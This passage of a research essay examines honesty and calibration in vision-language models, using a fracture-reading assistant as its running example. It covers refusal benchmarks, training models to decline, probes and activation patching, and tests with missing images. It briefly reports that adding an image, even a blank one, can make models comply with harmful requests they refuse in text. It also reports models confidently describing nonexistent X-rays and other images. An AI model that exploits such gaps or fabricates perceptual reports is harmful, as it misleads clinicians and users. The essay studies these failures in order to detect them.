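The reporter can learn the 70% figure only if the grader checks its answers against the real X-ray, or a reliable reading of it, to find which were wrong. A grader that works from the same encoding, or from the reporter's own description, can't tell which answers are wrong. It would rate "no fracture" equally plausible every time and could easily reward the reporter for sounding certain.

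Text-only honesty data can't teach the model how often the encoder misses fractures, because the encoder doesn't run on that data and its misses don't affect the reward. A model could learn from such data to say "I don't know" about obscure historical dates and still have no basis for giving a 70% probability that a wrist is fractured. Engineers could measure the encoder's error rate and put it in the prompt, which might work well, but the figure would come from their measurement and not from the honesty training.

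Even a well-learned figure depends on the training images. If the hospital moves the assistant to a clinic where half the X-rays with this encoding show fractures, "about 70%" will be too high, even though the system hasn't changed.

Some recent work directly addresses models' uncertainty about images. *VL-Calibration* (2026) argues that language priors can hide this uncertainty. It describes using reinforcement learning to train a model to state its confidence in what it saw separately from its confidence in its reasoning. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that confidence should respond to the quality of the visual evidence, and cites evidence that confidence is especially fragile when images are degraded or ambiguous.

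### How often models decline unanswerable visual questions

Text-only training might still help the model be honest about images. If it teaches a general habit of admitting doubt, and a poor image produces some internal sign of doubt, the habit could carry over even if the model never learns the encoder's exact error rate.

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, tested 28 models on 12,158 questions that the accompanying image can't answer. The questions are of four types, illustrated here with a picture of elephants:

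- Context dependent: why the elephants have gathered by the water.
- False premise: a question about the heavy blizzard, when there isn't one.
- Subjective or philosophical: whether the scene evokes the interconnectedness of living beings.
- Vague description: a question about "the thing", with nothing to show which thing.

The models declined only 21.3% of the time on average. Rates ranged from 7.4% for QVQ-72B to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B, though the two models are similar in size. Across the open models, size explained only about a fifth of the variation in refusal rates.

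These figures make the models look worse than they would in ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five strong models had tried to answer it, so the benchmark consists of questions that models tend to get wrong by trying to answer. The models are also old. About a third of the questions are like asking whether a scene evokes interconnectedness, and it isn't obvious that an honest system should decline to answer those. The false-premise and context-dependent questions are better evidence about honesty, and models declined those more often.

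The experiment with degraded images is more relevant to the encoder. Zhu and colleagues damaged 250 of the images and asked five models 1,000 questions. Random noise generally made the models less likely to decline, while reducing the contrast had mixed effects. They suggest that a noisy image still contains enough visible patterns to give the model a false impression of understanding the scene. Whatever the cause, a reporter that allowed for its encoder's reliability should become more cautious as the image gets worse, and these models mostly didn't.

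### Training a model to decline

Zhu and colleagues then trained three models to decline, using example refusals and several kinds of preference training, which greatly raised refusal rates. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate rose from 28.9% to 98.9% after training on example refusals, but its average score for explaining its refusals fell from 6.99 to 3.10 out of 10. In a separate run, training with a preference method called DPO brought the same model's refusal rate to 99.9% on different images, but its score on MMMU, a general test of knowledge and reasoning with images, fell from 50.9 to 17.0. Most of the other runs left MMMU scores almost unchanged, so this drop is avoidable, but it can't be detected from the refusal rate alone.

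The AI judges that scored the refusals and explanations didn't see the images. This is acceptable for counting refusals, because every question was supposed to be unanswerable, but it is less reliable for checking whether the stated reasons were true of the images.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) examined such refusals more closely in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, using 900 MoHoBench questions and three models. After training on example refusals, the models declined 88–95% of the questions without any special instruction. But for some combinations of model and training method, up to a third of replies contained both a refusal and an attempt at an answer. A reply like "I can't tell from this image, but the bone is probably broken" may be a sensible hedge or a guess with a disclaimer, and counting refusals doesn't show which.

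Another experiment varied the instructions while keeping each image and question the same. Telling InternVL3-2B to refuse requests that "should not be answered", with no mention of images, raised its refusal rate by 41 percentage points. An instruction specifically about insufficient evidence in the image raised it by 27 points. If the model had recognised that evidence was missing, the specific instruction should have been enough to make it refuse. This suggests that a high refusal rate can reflect a general readiness to refuse.

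None of the trained models refused any of 176 simple requests to describe an image, so they hadn't learned to refuse everything. But these requests are very easy to recognise as answerable. A harder test would mix unanswerable questions with answerable ones about fine details.

### Practice at declining compared with practice on bad images

The most direct evidence comes from Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They asked models the same question with its proper image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's scan) and a wrong image of a different kind. They counted a reply as a false answer if it treated an invalid image as if it supported the question. In the experiments below, they trained only small sets of weights added to the language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and varied the training examples.

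| Training examples | False answers on invalid images | Refusals on valid images |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Valid images, plus unanswerable text questions | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| Valid images, plus black images | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Valid images, plus black images and both kinds of wrong image | 6.1% | 22.2% |

The third row comes closest to generic honesty training. The model practised declining because of the question but never because of the image, and it still gave false answers 77.3% of the time. Its training included images, so this isn't a pure test of text-only data, but text-only data would seem to help even less. The learning can also be very narrow, as in the fourth row. After practising on black images, the model declined every black image in the test but gave false answers to about 92% of the wrong images.

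A check against human labels showed that the AI judge overcounts false answers, so the true rates are probably lower. This overcounting is much too small to explain the gap between 77.3% and 6.1%, and repeating both kinds of training with other random seeds gave similar results. However, the model in the last row also refused more than a fifth of the valid images.

This training also made the model more sensitive to poor image quality. As Ahmed and colleagues blurred the valid images, the fully trained model's refusals rose from 22% to 75%. This is a desirable change, and the opposite of the effect noise had on the models in MoHoBench, although the studies used different kinds of damage. The encoder was frozen throughout, so the language model learned to respond to differences that were already in the encoding, which the data processing inequality allows.

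The order of training matters too. In Ahmed and colleagues' full method, one stage trains the connector to tell right images from wrong ones, and the other trains the language model to decline the wrong ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave false answers on 6–14% of invalid images when the connector stage came first and 51–58% when it came last, compared with 45% for the original model. Training the connector last had largely undone the language model's ability to decline wrong images. Several other models did equally well or better with the order reversed, so connector-first isn't always better. Still, the Qwen result is a good reason to list the stages of a training map in order and to repeat the honesty tests after any later change to a connector.

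Training a model to admit one kind of ignorance about images can also lead it to admit another. In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 each question ten times and compared its answers with the correct one. They then trained it to answer the questions it usually got right and say "I don't know" to the rest, again changing only the language model. In the 7-billion-parameter version, training on example replies raised the combined share of correct answers and justified refusals from 47.6% to 67.1%, but correct answers alone fell from 45.8% to 34.4%. ORPO, a preference-training method, raised the combined share to 60.0% without reducing correct answers.

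The training images were all clear, but the model trained on example replies also declined 95.6% of questions about blurred or obscured photographs. The original model declined about 84% when told to admit ignorance. This is encouraging but not strong evidence that the training transferred to unclear images, because the test counted only refusals and a model that refused every question would have scored 100%.

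### What safety training suggests about transfer

Skills learned from text often carry over to images. *Mage-VL* (2026) reports that text-only instruction tuning, followed by reinforcement learning with images, gave better results on image benchmarks than a standard recipe with image-based tuning. A reasoning skill can work on whatever content reaches the language model, but knowing how often the encoder fails requires information about the encoder.

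Researchers have studied transfer more thoroughly for safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, than for honesty training. Several papers from 2025 found that the effect of safety training weakened when developers added vision. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) describes cases where even a blank image led a model to comply with a request it would have refused in text alone. That paper and *VLM-Guard* (2025) attribute the weakening to the modality gap, the separation of image vectors and text vectors into different regions inside the model. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) found that adding an image shifted the model's internal activations towards those typical of safe requests.

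Newer models refuse harmful requests more reliably when the harm is in the text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from 2 to 32 billion parameters in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97.0% of directly harmful requests without an image and 98.1% with a harmful image. The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% to 76.9%.

The results are much less consistent when the harm is only in the image. Li and colleagues paired harmful pictures with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. Refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% across the models, compared with 62% to 100% when the image contained the harmful request as written words. The researchers also found a small set of neurons in each model, 88 on average, that drove refusals of harmful text. Replacing those neurons' activations with their average for harmless requests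 cut refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. They found no comparable set for harmful images. Refusal behaviour learned from text seems to work best when the image gives the language model something close to text.

Honesty about perception is probably harder to transfer than safety. The encoder can pass on the harmful content of a picture, but if it loses a fracture in an image, the encoding contains no trace of it that could prompt the language model to admit doubt.

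### What joint training can and can't change

The obvious response is to stop freezing the encoder. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested this by training all the weights of a vision-language model on 20,000 examples, each with an image, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers with DPO, which also uses the rejected ones. They then detached the encoder and tested it alone.

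With a 3-billion-parameter language model, DPO made the encoder 1.8 percentage points more accurate at classifying photographs than ordinary fine-tuning did. The encoder was also better at locating objects, and the training signal that reached it was more concentrated on the parts of the image relevant to the question. GRPO, a different reinforcement learning method, gave similar gains. So a reward on the final answer can change what information an encoder keeps. But Song and colleagues measured accuracy, which doesn't establish that the model's answers more often acknowledged what it couldn't see.

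The X-ray example shows what joint training could add. Suppose 100 X-rays share an encoding, 30 of them show a fracture, and joint training teaches the encoder to separate out 10 of those 30. The reporter can now identify those 10 correctly, but the other 90, including 70 without a fracture, still look alike. If it answers "no fracture" for all 90, it makes 20 errors instead of the original 30. Honesty training of the language model alone could not achieve this reduction. The calibrated confidence for the 90 is now 70/90, or about 78%, so a reporter that still gives 70% is underconfident. Engineers therefore need to recalibrate the reporter whenever they improve the encoder.

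An honesty reward that reaches the encoder could encourage this kind of improvement, depending on what the grader checks. With a Brier score based on the real X-rays, the best achievable average penalty falls from 0.21 to about 0.16 once the encoder separates those 10 fractures, so the reward favors keeping more detail. A reward that checks only whether the reporter's statement matches the reporter's own judgment doesn't favor more detail, because the two can match perfectly even when the encoding is poor.

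Making every weight trainable doesn't change what the loss rewards. Ahmed and colleagues prove that using the image can lower the ordinary training loss by at most I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. If the question nearly determines the answer, that gain is close to zero. They also point out that the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to missing or mismatched images, because the training data contain none. Both results hold whether or not the encoder is frozen. Li and colleagues' findings are consistent with this, since the gap between text safety and image safety also appeared in the four models that their developers describe as natively multimodal.

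He and colleagues compared models with different designs and found that the two kinds of improvement reduce different errors. Stronger encoders and higher resolution reduced confusion between things that look alike, while better alignment between images and text reduced guessing when the evidence was insufficient. This is suggestive at best, because they had only 100 questions about insufficient evidence and the models differed in many ways at once. But it agrees with the X-ray example, where seeing more fractures and admitting doubt about the rest are separate improvements.

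Joint training also has no effect on information lost or mistakes made outside the parts it trains. If software shrinks the X-ray until the fracture line disappears, the encoder never receives that detail, however well it is trained. And if the hospital's assistant relies on a separate fracture detector that returns only "no fracture", training the encoder, connector and language model together doesn't correct the detector's mistakes.

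## Checking whether an image detail was lost or overridden

Suppose the assistant receives an intact X-ray on which a radiologist can see a fracture, but it writes "no fracture". The detail may have been lost, so that the encoder's output contains no information about the fracture. It may instead have been overridden, which means the information is in the vectors that reach the language model, but the answer follows the language prior. That prior may favour "no fracture" because so many reports contain the phrase.

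The user sees the same sentence whether the detail was lost or overridden, but the difference matters to anyone who has to repair or judge the system. If the detail was lost before it reached the language model, the model made an honest mistake, and training it can at best teach it to hedge. If the detail reached the model but was overridden, training the model might be enough to fix the problem, and the report may have gone against the model's own judgment.

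To check whether an image detail was lost or overridden, researchers look at activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the detail from the activations, which can show that the information is present. Activation patching can show whether the model uses that information. Researchers replace some activations in one run with those from another and check whether the output changes.

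### Pairs of images that CLIP confuses

The best-known evidence for loss comes from *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), which is now fairly old. Tong, Liu and colleagues searched two large image collections for CLIP-blind pairs, which are pairs of images that look clearly different but that CLIP encodes almost identically. A pair qualified if the similarity between its two vectors was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point the same way.

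They wrote simple questions about the differences in 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. A model scored a point only if it was right about both images, so guessing would earn about 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%, and even those two did far worse than people.

A model can score below chance by giving the same answer to both images, which makes it right once and wrong once in every pair. We would expect this if the two images look the same to the model. But a model that ignored the images and answered from its prior would do the same, so the scores alone can't show whether the detail was lost or overridden.

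Two further results in the paper are better evidence. The researchers sorted the questions into nine types, such as orientation and counting, and found that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to fail on the types where CLIP failed. The correlation was above 0.7, though over only nine data points. Adding DINOv2's features to a LLaVA-style model also improved its answers about visual details. Making CLIP larger helped with only two of the nine types.

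Still, a similarity of 0.95 leaves some difference between the images. It is also computed from CLIP's summary vector for each whole image, whereas LLaVA's connector receives the patch vectors, which may differ more. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, by Takishita, Gala and colleagues, studied three models built on CLIP and found that its features give the language model readily usable information despite their known weaknesses.

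### Testing LLaVA one part at a time

Jing and colleagues tried to locate the fault by testing LLaVA's parts separately. They mainly used POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Its hardest questions are about absent objects that often appear with the ones shown.

When Jing and colleagues replaced the photograph with a correct written list of its objects, the language model from LLaVA-7B answered at least 99.67% of the questions correctly, compared with 85–87% for the full model with the photograph. CLIP, which supplies LLaVA's image encoder, was right 83–87% of the time when choosing between a true and a false sentence about each image. Probe accuracy fell by less than 2% between the connector's input and its output. They concluded that the errors came partly from the encoder and partly from the connector, which preserves visual information but aligns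 it poorly with text.

The written list makes the task much easier, because the model only has to find the word "chair" in it. Success with the list shows that the language model can use a fact given as text, but not that the image vectors lacked that fact. CLIP's matching score is also a poor measure of what its vectors contain. On one set of questions, CLIP scored 83.33%, while LLaVA-13B, which takes its image vectors from CLIP, scored 91.33%.

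The results for attributes and relations, such as an object's colour or what it is standing on, don't fit the conclusion well either. Giving LLaVA-7B correct written facts raised its accuracy on attributes only from 64.67% to 68.29%, and its accuracy on relations fell. That model's language part was therefore unreliable even when it was given the answer in writing.

### Errors about colour and material

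In a more recent study, *When Visual Signals Mislead*, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) also attribute wrong answers to the visual evidence. They collected 10,791 answers from three small models to questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether a denim jacket is leather. For each question, they subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes", once with the real picture and once with a plain grey one. They called the first difference the visual signal and the second the prior. Wrong "yes" answers had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.84 with the visual signal, but only 0.07 to 0.18 with the prior.

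The first correlation largely follows from how the paper defines the visual signal. A model answers "yes" when "yes" scores higher than "no", so the paper's "visual signal" is the model's final decision, including whatever the prior contributed. The weak correlation for the prior is more informative because it means that a model's preference for "yes" or "no" when shown a blank picture hardly predicts which real pictures it will get wrong.

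Colours and materials also behaved differently. The prior helped predict which colour words got false "yes" answers, and correcting for it cut Qwen2.5-VL-3B's false-positive rate on colours from 33.8% to 22.2%. Part of that drop came from the model saying "yes" less often overall, and accuracy rose by only 1.2 percentage points. The same correction did not reduce the model's errors about materials. But a probe at layer 28 of the language model's 36 layers could have removed 10.8 points of false positives on materials, while adding 5.6 points of misses. Some of the information about rubber or leather had therefore survived the encoder and most of the language model, contrary to the loss account.

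### Details that reach the language model but not the answer

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) argued against loss as the explanation in their influential paper *Hidden in plain sight*. They compared full models with direct readouts of the same models' encoders on six tasks that require close looking, such as judging depth or finding the point in one picture that matches a marked point in another. The encoders did well, while the full models often fell to near chance.

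Fu and colleagues tested three explanations for the models' errors. The first was that visual information fades as it passes through the language model, but probes at every layer had accuracy close to the encoder's. The second was that the questions were poorly worded, but learned additions to the prompt gave only small gains that soon levelled off. The third was that the language model fails to use the visual information it receives. When they trained the encoder, connector and language model separately, training the language model helped most. Before this training, the models' multiple-choice answers also resembled the ones they gave without the images.

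Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Sophon* (2026), open models scored 35–55% on a test of spatial direction, although probes could recover the direction from both the encoder and the language model. Removing the answer options from the prompt changed the probes' accuracy by less than three points, so the probes weren't relying on the options alone. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) describes a similar failure with the slant of textured surfaces. The vectors entering the language model encoded slant as a continuous quantity, but the written estimates stuck to a few values.

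One reason may be that these details are hard to put into words. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that models do best at reporting things that have an established name, unlike a matching point or a slant of 37 degrees. A fracture has one, so these results may overstate the risk for the hospital's assistant.

Other details do seem to be lost early. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) placed probes at several points in the same models and found that the encoders themselves captured little about the arrangement of objects. For recognising objects in one standard photo set, however, BLIP-2 scored 98.0 at the encoder and 99.0 after the connector, but its written answers scored 38.0. The paper attributes this drop to the language model, along with errors in counting and in naming fine-grained categories. Loss and override can therefore both occur in one model, so a tester has to check each kind of detail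 separately.

### The logit lens

Probes need training examples for each fact. A quicker method, the logit lens, uses the way a language model turns its activations into words. At each position in the sequence the model keeps a vector, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and high-scoring tokens are likely to come next. These scores are called logits. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the vector from an earlier layer. If hₗ is the vector after layer l, the lens computes:

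softmax(W · norm(hₗ))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, W is the matrix that produces the scores, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result roughly indicates what the model would output if it stopped at layer l.

The lens needs no training, but its results are easy to over-interpret. Pretraining optimizes only the last layer's output to be decoded as words, so a word can score highly in the middle layers for reasons unrelated to the picture.

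### The blue-banana study

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues combined probes, the logit lens and patching to argue that image details are overridden rather than lost. They tested ten models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on 493 pictures altered to give an object an unusual colour, such as a blue banana, and 727 altered to reverse the usual sizes of two objects. A model that calls the blue banana yellow is following its prior about the colour of bananas.

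They first tracked "blue" and "yellow" through the layers with the logit lens. "Blue" took a stable lead over "yellow" between 36% and 71% of the way through the language model, depending on the model. At the last layer it was ahead for 58% to 96% of the colour pictures. The weaker models improved with size, and InternVL2 rose from 58% at 8 billion parameters to 87% at 26 billion. So the models usually favoured the colour in the picture, and the dispute is about the cases where they didn't.

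To test for loss in those cases, they measured how much a model's activations for the blue banana differed from its activations for an ordinary yellow one, at a layer before "blue" took the lead. If the failures came from loss, the difference should have been smaller when the model failed. But across the ten models, the average difference for successes was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average for failures. In six models the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, and in three of the other four the difference was larger for failures.

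The probe results were consistent, with AUCs above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the language model and about 0.99 or higher by halfway. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probe confidence was also nearly the same on pictures where the model failed and pictures where it succeeded, with average differences below 0.03.

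This is good evidence that the alteration reached the language model, but weaker evidence that the probes detected the colour itself. The paper acknowledges that they might have detected correlated features instead, and that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a better test.

The paper's definition of failure is a bigger problem. It counts a failure when "yellow" outscores "blue" at the position where the answer begins. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next, the correct colour ranked between 69th and 559th at that position, so the next word was probably something like "The". InternVL2 succeeded 58% of the time by this measure but 83.6% of the time in a later experiment on a subset of the same pictures, so many of the failures counted against it may have become correct answers.

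For the same reason, we shouldn't read much into one of the paper's main correlations. Across seven models, the success rate correlated strongly with the final gap between the two scores (0.847) but only weakly with the strength of the encoding (0.198). The paper defines success by which score is higher, so a strong correlation with the gap is to be expected.

### What the patching and steering add

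The researchers then ran nine of the models on 100 colour-altered pictures each. Partway through each run, they replaced the activations at every position with those from a run on the ordinary picture of the same object. This full-sequence patching changed 60–84% of answers from the colour in the picture to the object's usual colour. Replacing only the activations at the last token, the standard method for text-only models, changed 0–1%. In most models, nearly all of the effect came from image positions and almost none from text positions.

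So the answer depends on information spread over the image positions. The experiment is weaker evidence about override, because every flip changed a right answer to a wrong one. Putting a yellow banana's activations in every position is close to showing the model a yellow banana, so "yellow" is the natural answer. The paper treats the absence of flips from wrong to right as a sign that the effect works in only one direction, but activations from an ordinary picture would not be expected to change the answer to "blue".

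A direct test of override has to correct the model's wrong answers, and the researchers tried to do this with steering. They computed the average difference between activations for altered and ordinary pictures, then added it at every position while the model answered. They also tried adjusting selected features of the activations. In the three models tested, the best settings raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points. InternVL2 improved the most, from 83.6% to 87.4%, but more than three-quarters of its errors remained.

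Even these gains are hard to interpret, because the unusual colour is always the right answer in the altered pictures. A general push away from usual colours would therefore help without adding any information about the particular picture. The steering results don't fully support the conclusion that the models "already see" and only need help acting on what they see.

### Why patching one position does almost nothing

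*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) examines wrong POPE answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. In 68–91% of the errors, the logit lens showed the correct answer as the top word in at least one of the middle layers. Patching those layers corrected almost no answers (0 of 50 for LLaVA, 0 of 44 for Qwen, and at most 1 of 50 for InternVL3 at any one location), even though the logit lens result looks like override.

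The results are compatible because Zhang patched only one position at a time (the first token, the last image token or the last text token). LLaVA-1.5 has about 576 image positions. If traces of a fracture are spread over 30 of them, later layers can still use the other 29 after one is replaced. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also found almost no effect when they patched only the last token.

Zhang's choice of replacement activations is another reason to expect no effect. Suppose a photograph contains a chair and the model wrongly answers "no". Zhang took the replacement from a different question that the model had answered correctly, and whose correct answer had to be the opposite, in this case "no". The patch counted as a success only if it changed the first answer to "yes". But if the middle layers carry the answer, this patch should push the model further towards "no". The null result is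 therefore weak evidence about whether the signal affects the output.

Zhang also patched individual attention heads, the units that move information between positions, and found one exception: patching a single head in InternVL3 corrected 13 of 50 answers. But that head attended almost entirely to its own position. In a follow-up, patching it corrected 16 of 50 answers, while random noise of the same size corrected 7. The head may matter, but it isn't clear that it carries any information about the image.

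### Knowledge of the object or a lean towards "yes"

Before asking what happens to the correct answer in the middle layers, we should check that it reflects the picture at all. On POPE, the middle layers could look right much of the time simply by favouring "yes" to every question. The two explanations make different predictions:

| | Wrong "no" answers (object present) | Wrong "yes" answers (object absent) |
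|---|---|---|
| Middle layers track the object | correct answer often appears | correct answer often appears |
| Middle layers always favour "yes" | correct answer in 100% | correct answer in 0% |
| Zhang's reported figures | correct answer in 95–100% | correct answer in under 5% |

In LLaVA, 74% of the errors were wrong "no" answers, and the supposed knowledge appeared in 74.5% of errors. A constant bias toward one answer would produce almost exactly these figures, so the 74.5% may just be another count of the wrong "no" answers.

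The other two models are less clear-cut, because Zhang's counts for them don't match the "under 5%" figure. The counts imply that a "no" appeared somewhere in the middle layers for 18 of Qwen's 42 wrong "yes" answers and 16 of InternVL3's 116, so the lean toward "yes" wasn't constant in those cases. But a case counted even if "no" appeared in only one middle layer, out of 12 in Qwen and 21 in InternVL3, so these cases aren't strong evidence that the models knew the right answer either.

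The result of Zhang's attempted repair of LLaVA is also consistent with a bias towards answering "no". Adding the scores from layer 12 to the final scores corrected 128 of 149 wrong "no" answers and none of 51 wrong "yes" answers. Making the model more likely to answer "yes" regardless of the image would do the same, and would also make some correct "no" answers wrong. Zhang doesn't claim a gain in overall accuracy.

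The LessWrong post *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model* describes a small experiment that tested the lean toward "yes" more directly. LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked whether there was a lamp in each of 39 photographs that had none, and it said "yes" every time. At the position where the answer begins, its preference for "yes" began rising around layer 13 and peaked around layer 20. The curve was nearly the same for objects that were present.

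The image positions, however, did distinguish objects in the picture from absent ones. The word for an object in the picture had a median rank of 16 among 32,000 tokens, compared with 111 for the absent lamp and 430 for an absent object that the question didn't mention. When the question became a choice, such as "a lamp or a dog?", the model was right 77 times out of 78. The model therefore had usable information about the pictures, even though the middle-layer "yes" didn't reflect it. But the experiment was very small, and the model could have answered the choice questions by recognising the dog, without registering that the lamp was absent.

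The same check casts doubt on part of the study of materials. Zhang, Zhan and Wang report that the signal for difficult materials is strong at layer 17, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 35, and collapses by the last layer. Their ratio is the average yes-minus-no score divided by its standard deviation, so a ratio of 35 means that the score barely changes from picture to picture and can't distinguish leather from denim. The layer-28 probe is much better evidence that the information was there.

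### Which component might do the overriding

If the prior does override the picture, researchers disagree about which component is responsible. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, switched off parts of LLaVA-7B as it described photographs. Attention modules contributed 3.5 times as much to invented objects as feed-forward modules, which process each position separately. The attention heads most responsible gave 4.75 times as much weight to text as to the image, a bias they seem to have inherited from the original language model. Reducing their attention to text cut the number of invented objects, while increasing attention to the image had no effect.

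Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, attribute the errors to the feed-forward modules instead. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they found that attention pushed towards the correct answer even when the model was wrong, while feed-forward modules in layers 16 to 22 pushed the other way. This analysis included only ten wrong answers. Weakening the feed-forward module at layer 18 by 60% raised accuracy on one set of hard POPE questions from 85.1% to 85.2% and lowered it on another from 80.4% to 79.5%. If that module caused many of the errors, weakening it should have improved accuracy more.

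The two studies may disagree partly because their tasks differ. As a model writes a long description, it has more and more of its own text to rely on, whereas a POPE answer is a single word. Yang and colleagues' intervention worked better, so I give their account more weight for descriptions, but neither study identifies a general mechanism.

### A procedure for classifying an error

A tester with access to the model's activations can combine these methods, but should first check that the label is correct. In the study of materials, 18 of 20 false "yes" answers about steel were for objects that did look metallic, and removing such cases cut the false-positive rate from 45.5% to 4.5%. In the wrist example, a second radiologist should confirm the fracture.

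1. **Probe the encoder.** Train a probe on scans with and without fractures, then test it on new patients. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares each probe with 1,000 versions trained on shuffled answers, which shows what score chance alone could produce. It also warns that a poor result from averaged features doesn't prove the information is absent. If a fracture affects 10 of 729 patches, averaging dilutes it to about 1.4% of the total, so the tester should also probe individual patches.

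2. **Probe the language model.** Repeat the test just after the connector and at several later layers, and compare the scans that the assistant got right with those it got wrong. The choice of layer matters. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information for separating objects from their background built up over the first two-thirds of the language model and then fell steeply. The probe should also fail when the image is removed, since *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites evidence that probes and steering can otherwise overstate how much a model relies on the picture.

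3. **Patch all the image positions.** Take a scan with a fracture that the assistant missed, and replace its image activations with those from a similar scan without one. The answer will probably stay "no fracture", so measure the change in the scores. If the score for "fracture" drops, the original evidence was having some effect but not enough. Also try activations from a scan whose fracture the assistant reported correctly, to check that patching at this layer can change the answer.

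4. **Classify the error.** Use the pattern of results, and leave the error unclassified if they conflict.

| Encoder probe | Language-model probe | Effect of patching on the scores | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails, even on individual patches | Fails | None | Lost in the encoder or before it |
| Succeeds | Fails just after the connector | None | Lost in the connector |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Small change in the expected direction | Used but outweighed |
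| Succeeds | Succeeds | None, though the control patch works | Present but unused |

If a test shows that an image detail was used but outweighed, the cause may be the language prior or a general tendency to answer "no". To tell which, the tester should also ask the question in the opposite form ("Is this bone intact?") and as a choice between two descriptions.

With a closed model, a tester can do little beyond these changes of wording, but can also alter the picture and check whether the answer changes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) did this with well-known visual illusions, and many models kept the same answer after the change had made it wrong. An unchanged answer shows that it wasn't based on the altered detail, but not whether the detail was lost or overridden.

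### What an unused signal says about the model's judgment

If the procedure finds a fracture signal that the assistant didn't use, that doesn't show that the model knew about the fracture and denied it. The probe is a classifier that the tester trained, using correct labels that the model never had. A good enough classifier could also find the fracture in the original image file, even though a file can't judge whether a bone is broken.

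Under the definition of an honesty bug, the tester needs to know what the reporter judged to be true when it made its claim. A readable signal is stronger evidence of that judgment if it is accurate both when a claim is true and when it is false, if changing it changes the model's output, and if the model relies on it when answering related questions. LLaVA's middle-layer "yes" does not meet the first condition. The object information at its image positions is stronger evidence, because it distinguished present objects from absent ones and editing it changed the model's descriptions. In one case, after the experimenter replaced "dog" with "cat", the model described a Dalmatian as a spotted cat.

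Even then, the model may have had the evidence without drawing the conclusion. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) raised the accuracy of several families of models, without training, by highlighting the image regions that the models' deeper layers attended to. If a model does better once someone points to the evidence, it probably hadn't made full use of that evidence before, which looks more like carelessness than lying. Whether an unused signal should count as the system's knowledge is a separate question. If the reporter writes "no fracture" when a fracture signal was readable but unused, and its trace contains no mention of a fracture, the verdict on its honesty should be "inconclusive".

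## Testing what the system says when an image or tool result is missing

Fault injection means removing, breaking or falsifying an input on purpose and checking what the system reports. Testers can do this even with a closed model, by leaving out the image or disabling a tool. A reply about a missing scan is easier to analyse than a misreading of a real one, because no encoder or connector processed anything and every visual detail must have come from the language model. When the assistant misses a fracture in a scan it received, a tester may need probes and patching to find out why, and may still be unable to tell whether the assistant was honest.

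### Questions without their images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading commercial models about images that didn't exist. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from chest X-rays and skin lesions to handwriting and birds. For example, they asked what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray. They sent each question as text alone, with no system prompt and no hint that anything was missing.

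The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details of missing images more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 wrote a full radiology report on a nonexistent chest X-ray. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked about the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

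Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge the replies, without giving it the questions. They counted a reply as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed some uncertainty. This rule can miss a hedged description of a nonexistent X-ray, and it can wrongly count a reply that gives general information and describes no image.

These replies fail a record-based test of honesty, because the run contains no image for them to describe. It is less clear that they go against the model's own judgment. They look more like confabulation than lying, because in the paper's benchmark runs the reasoning traces also described the nonexistent images, in much the same way as traces from runs with real images.

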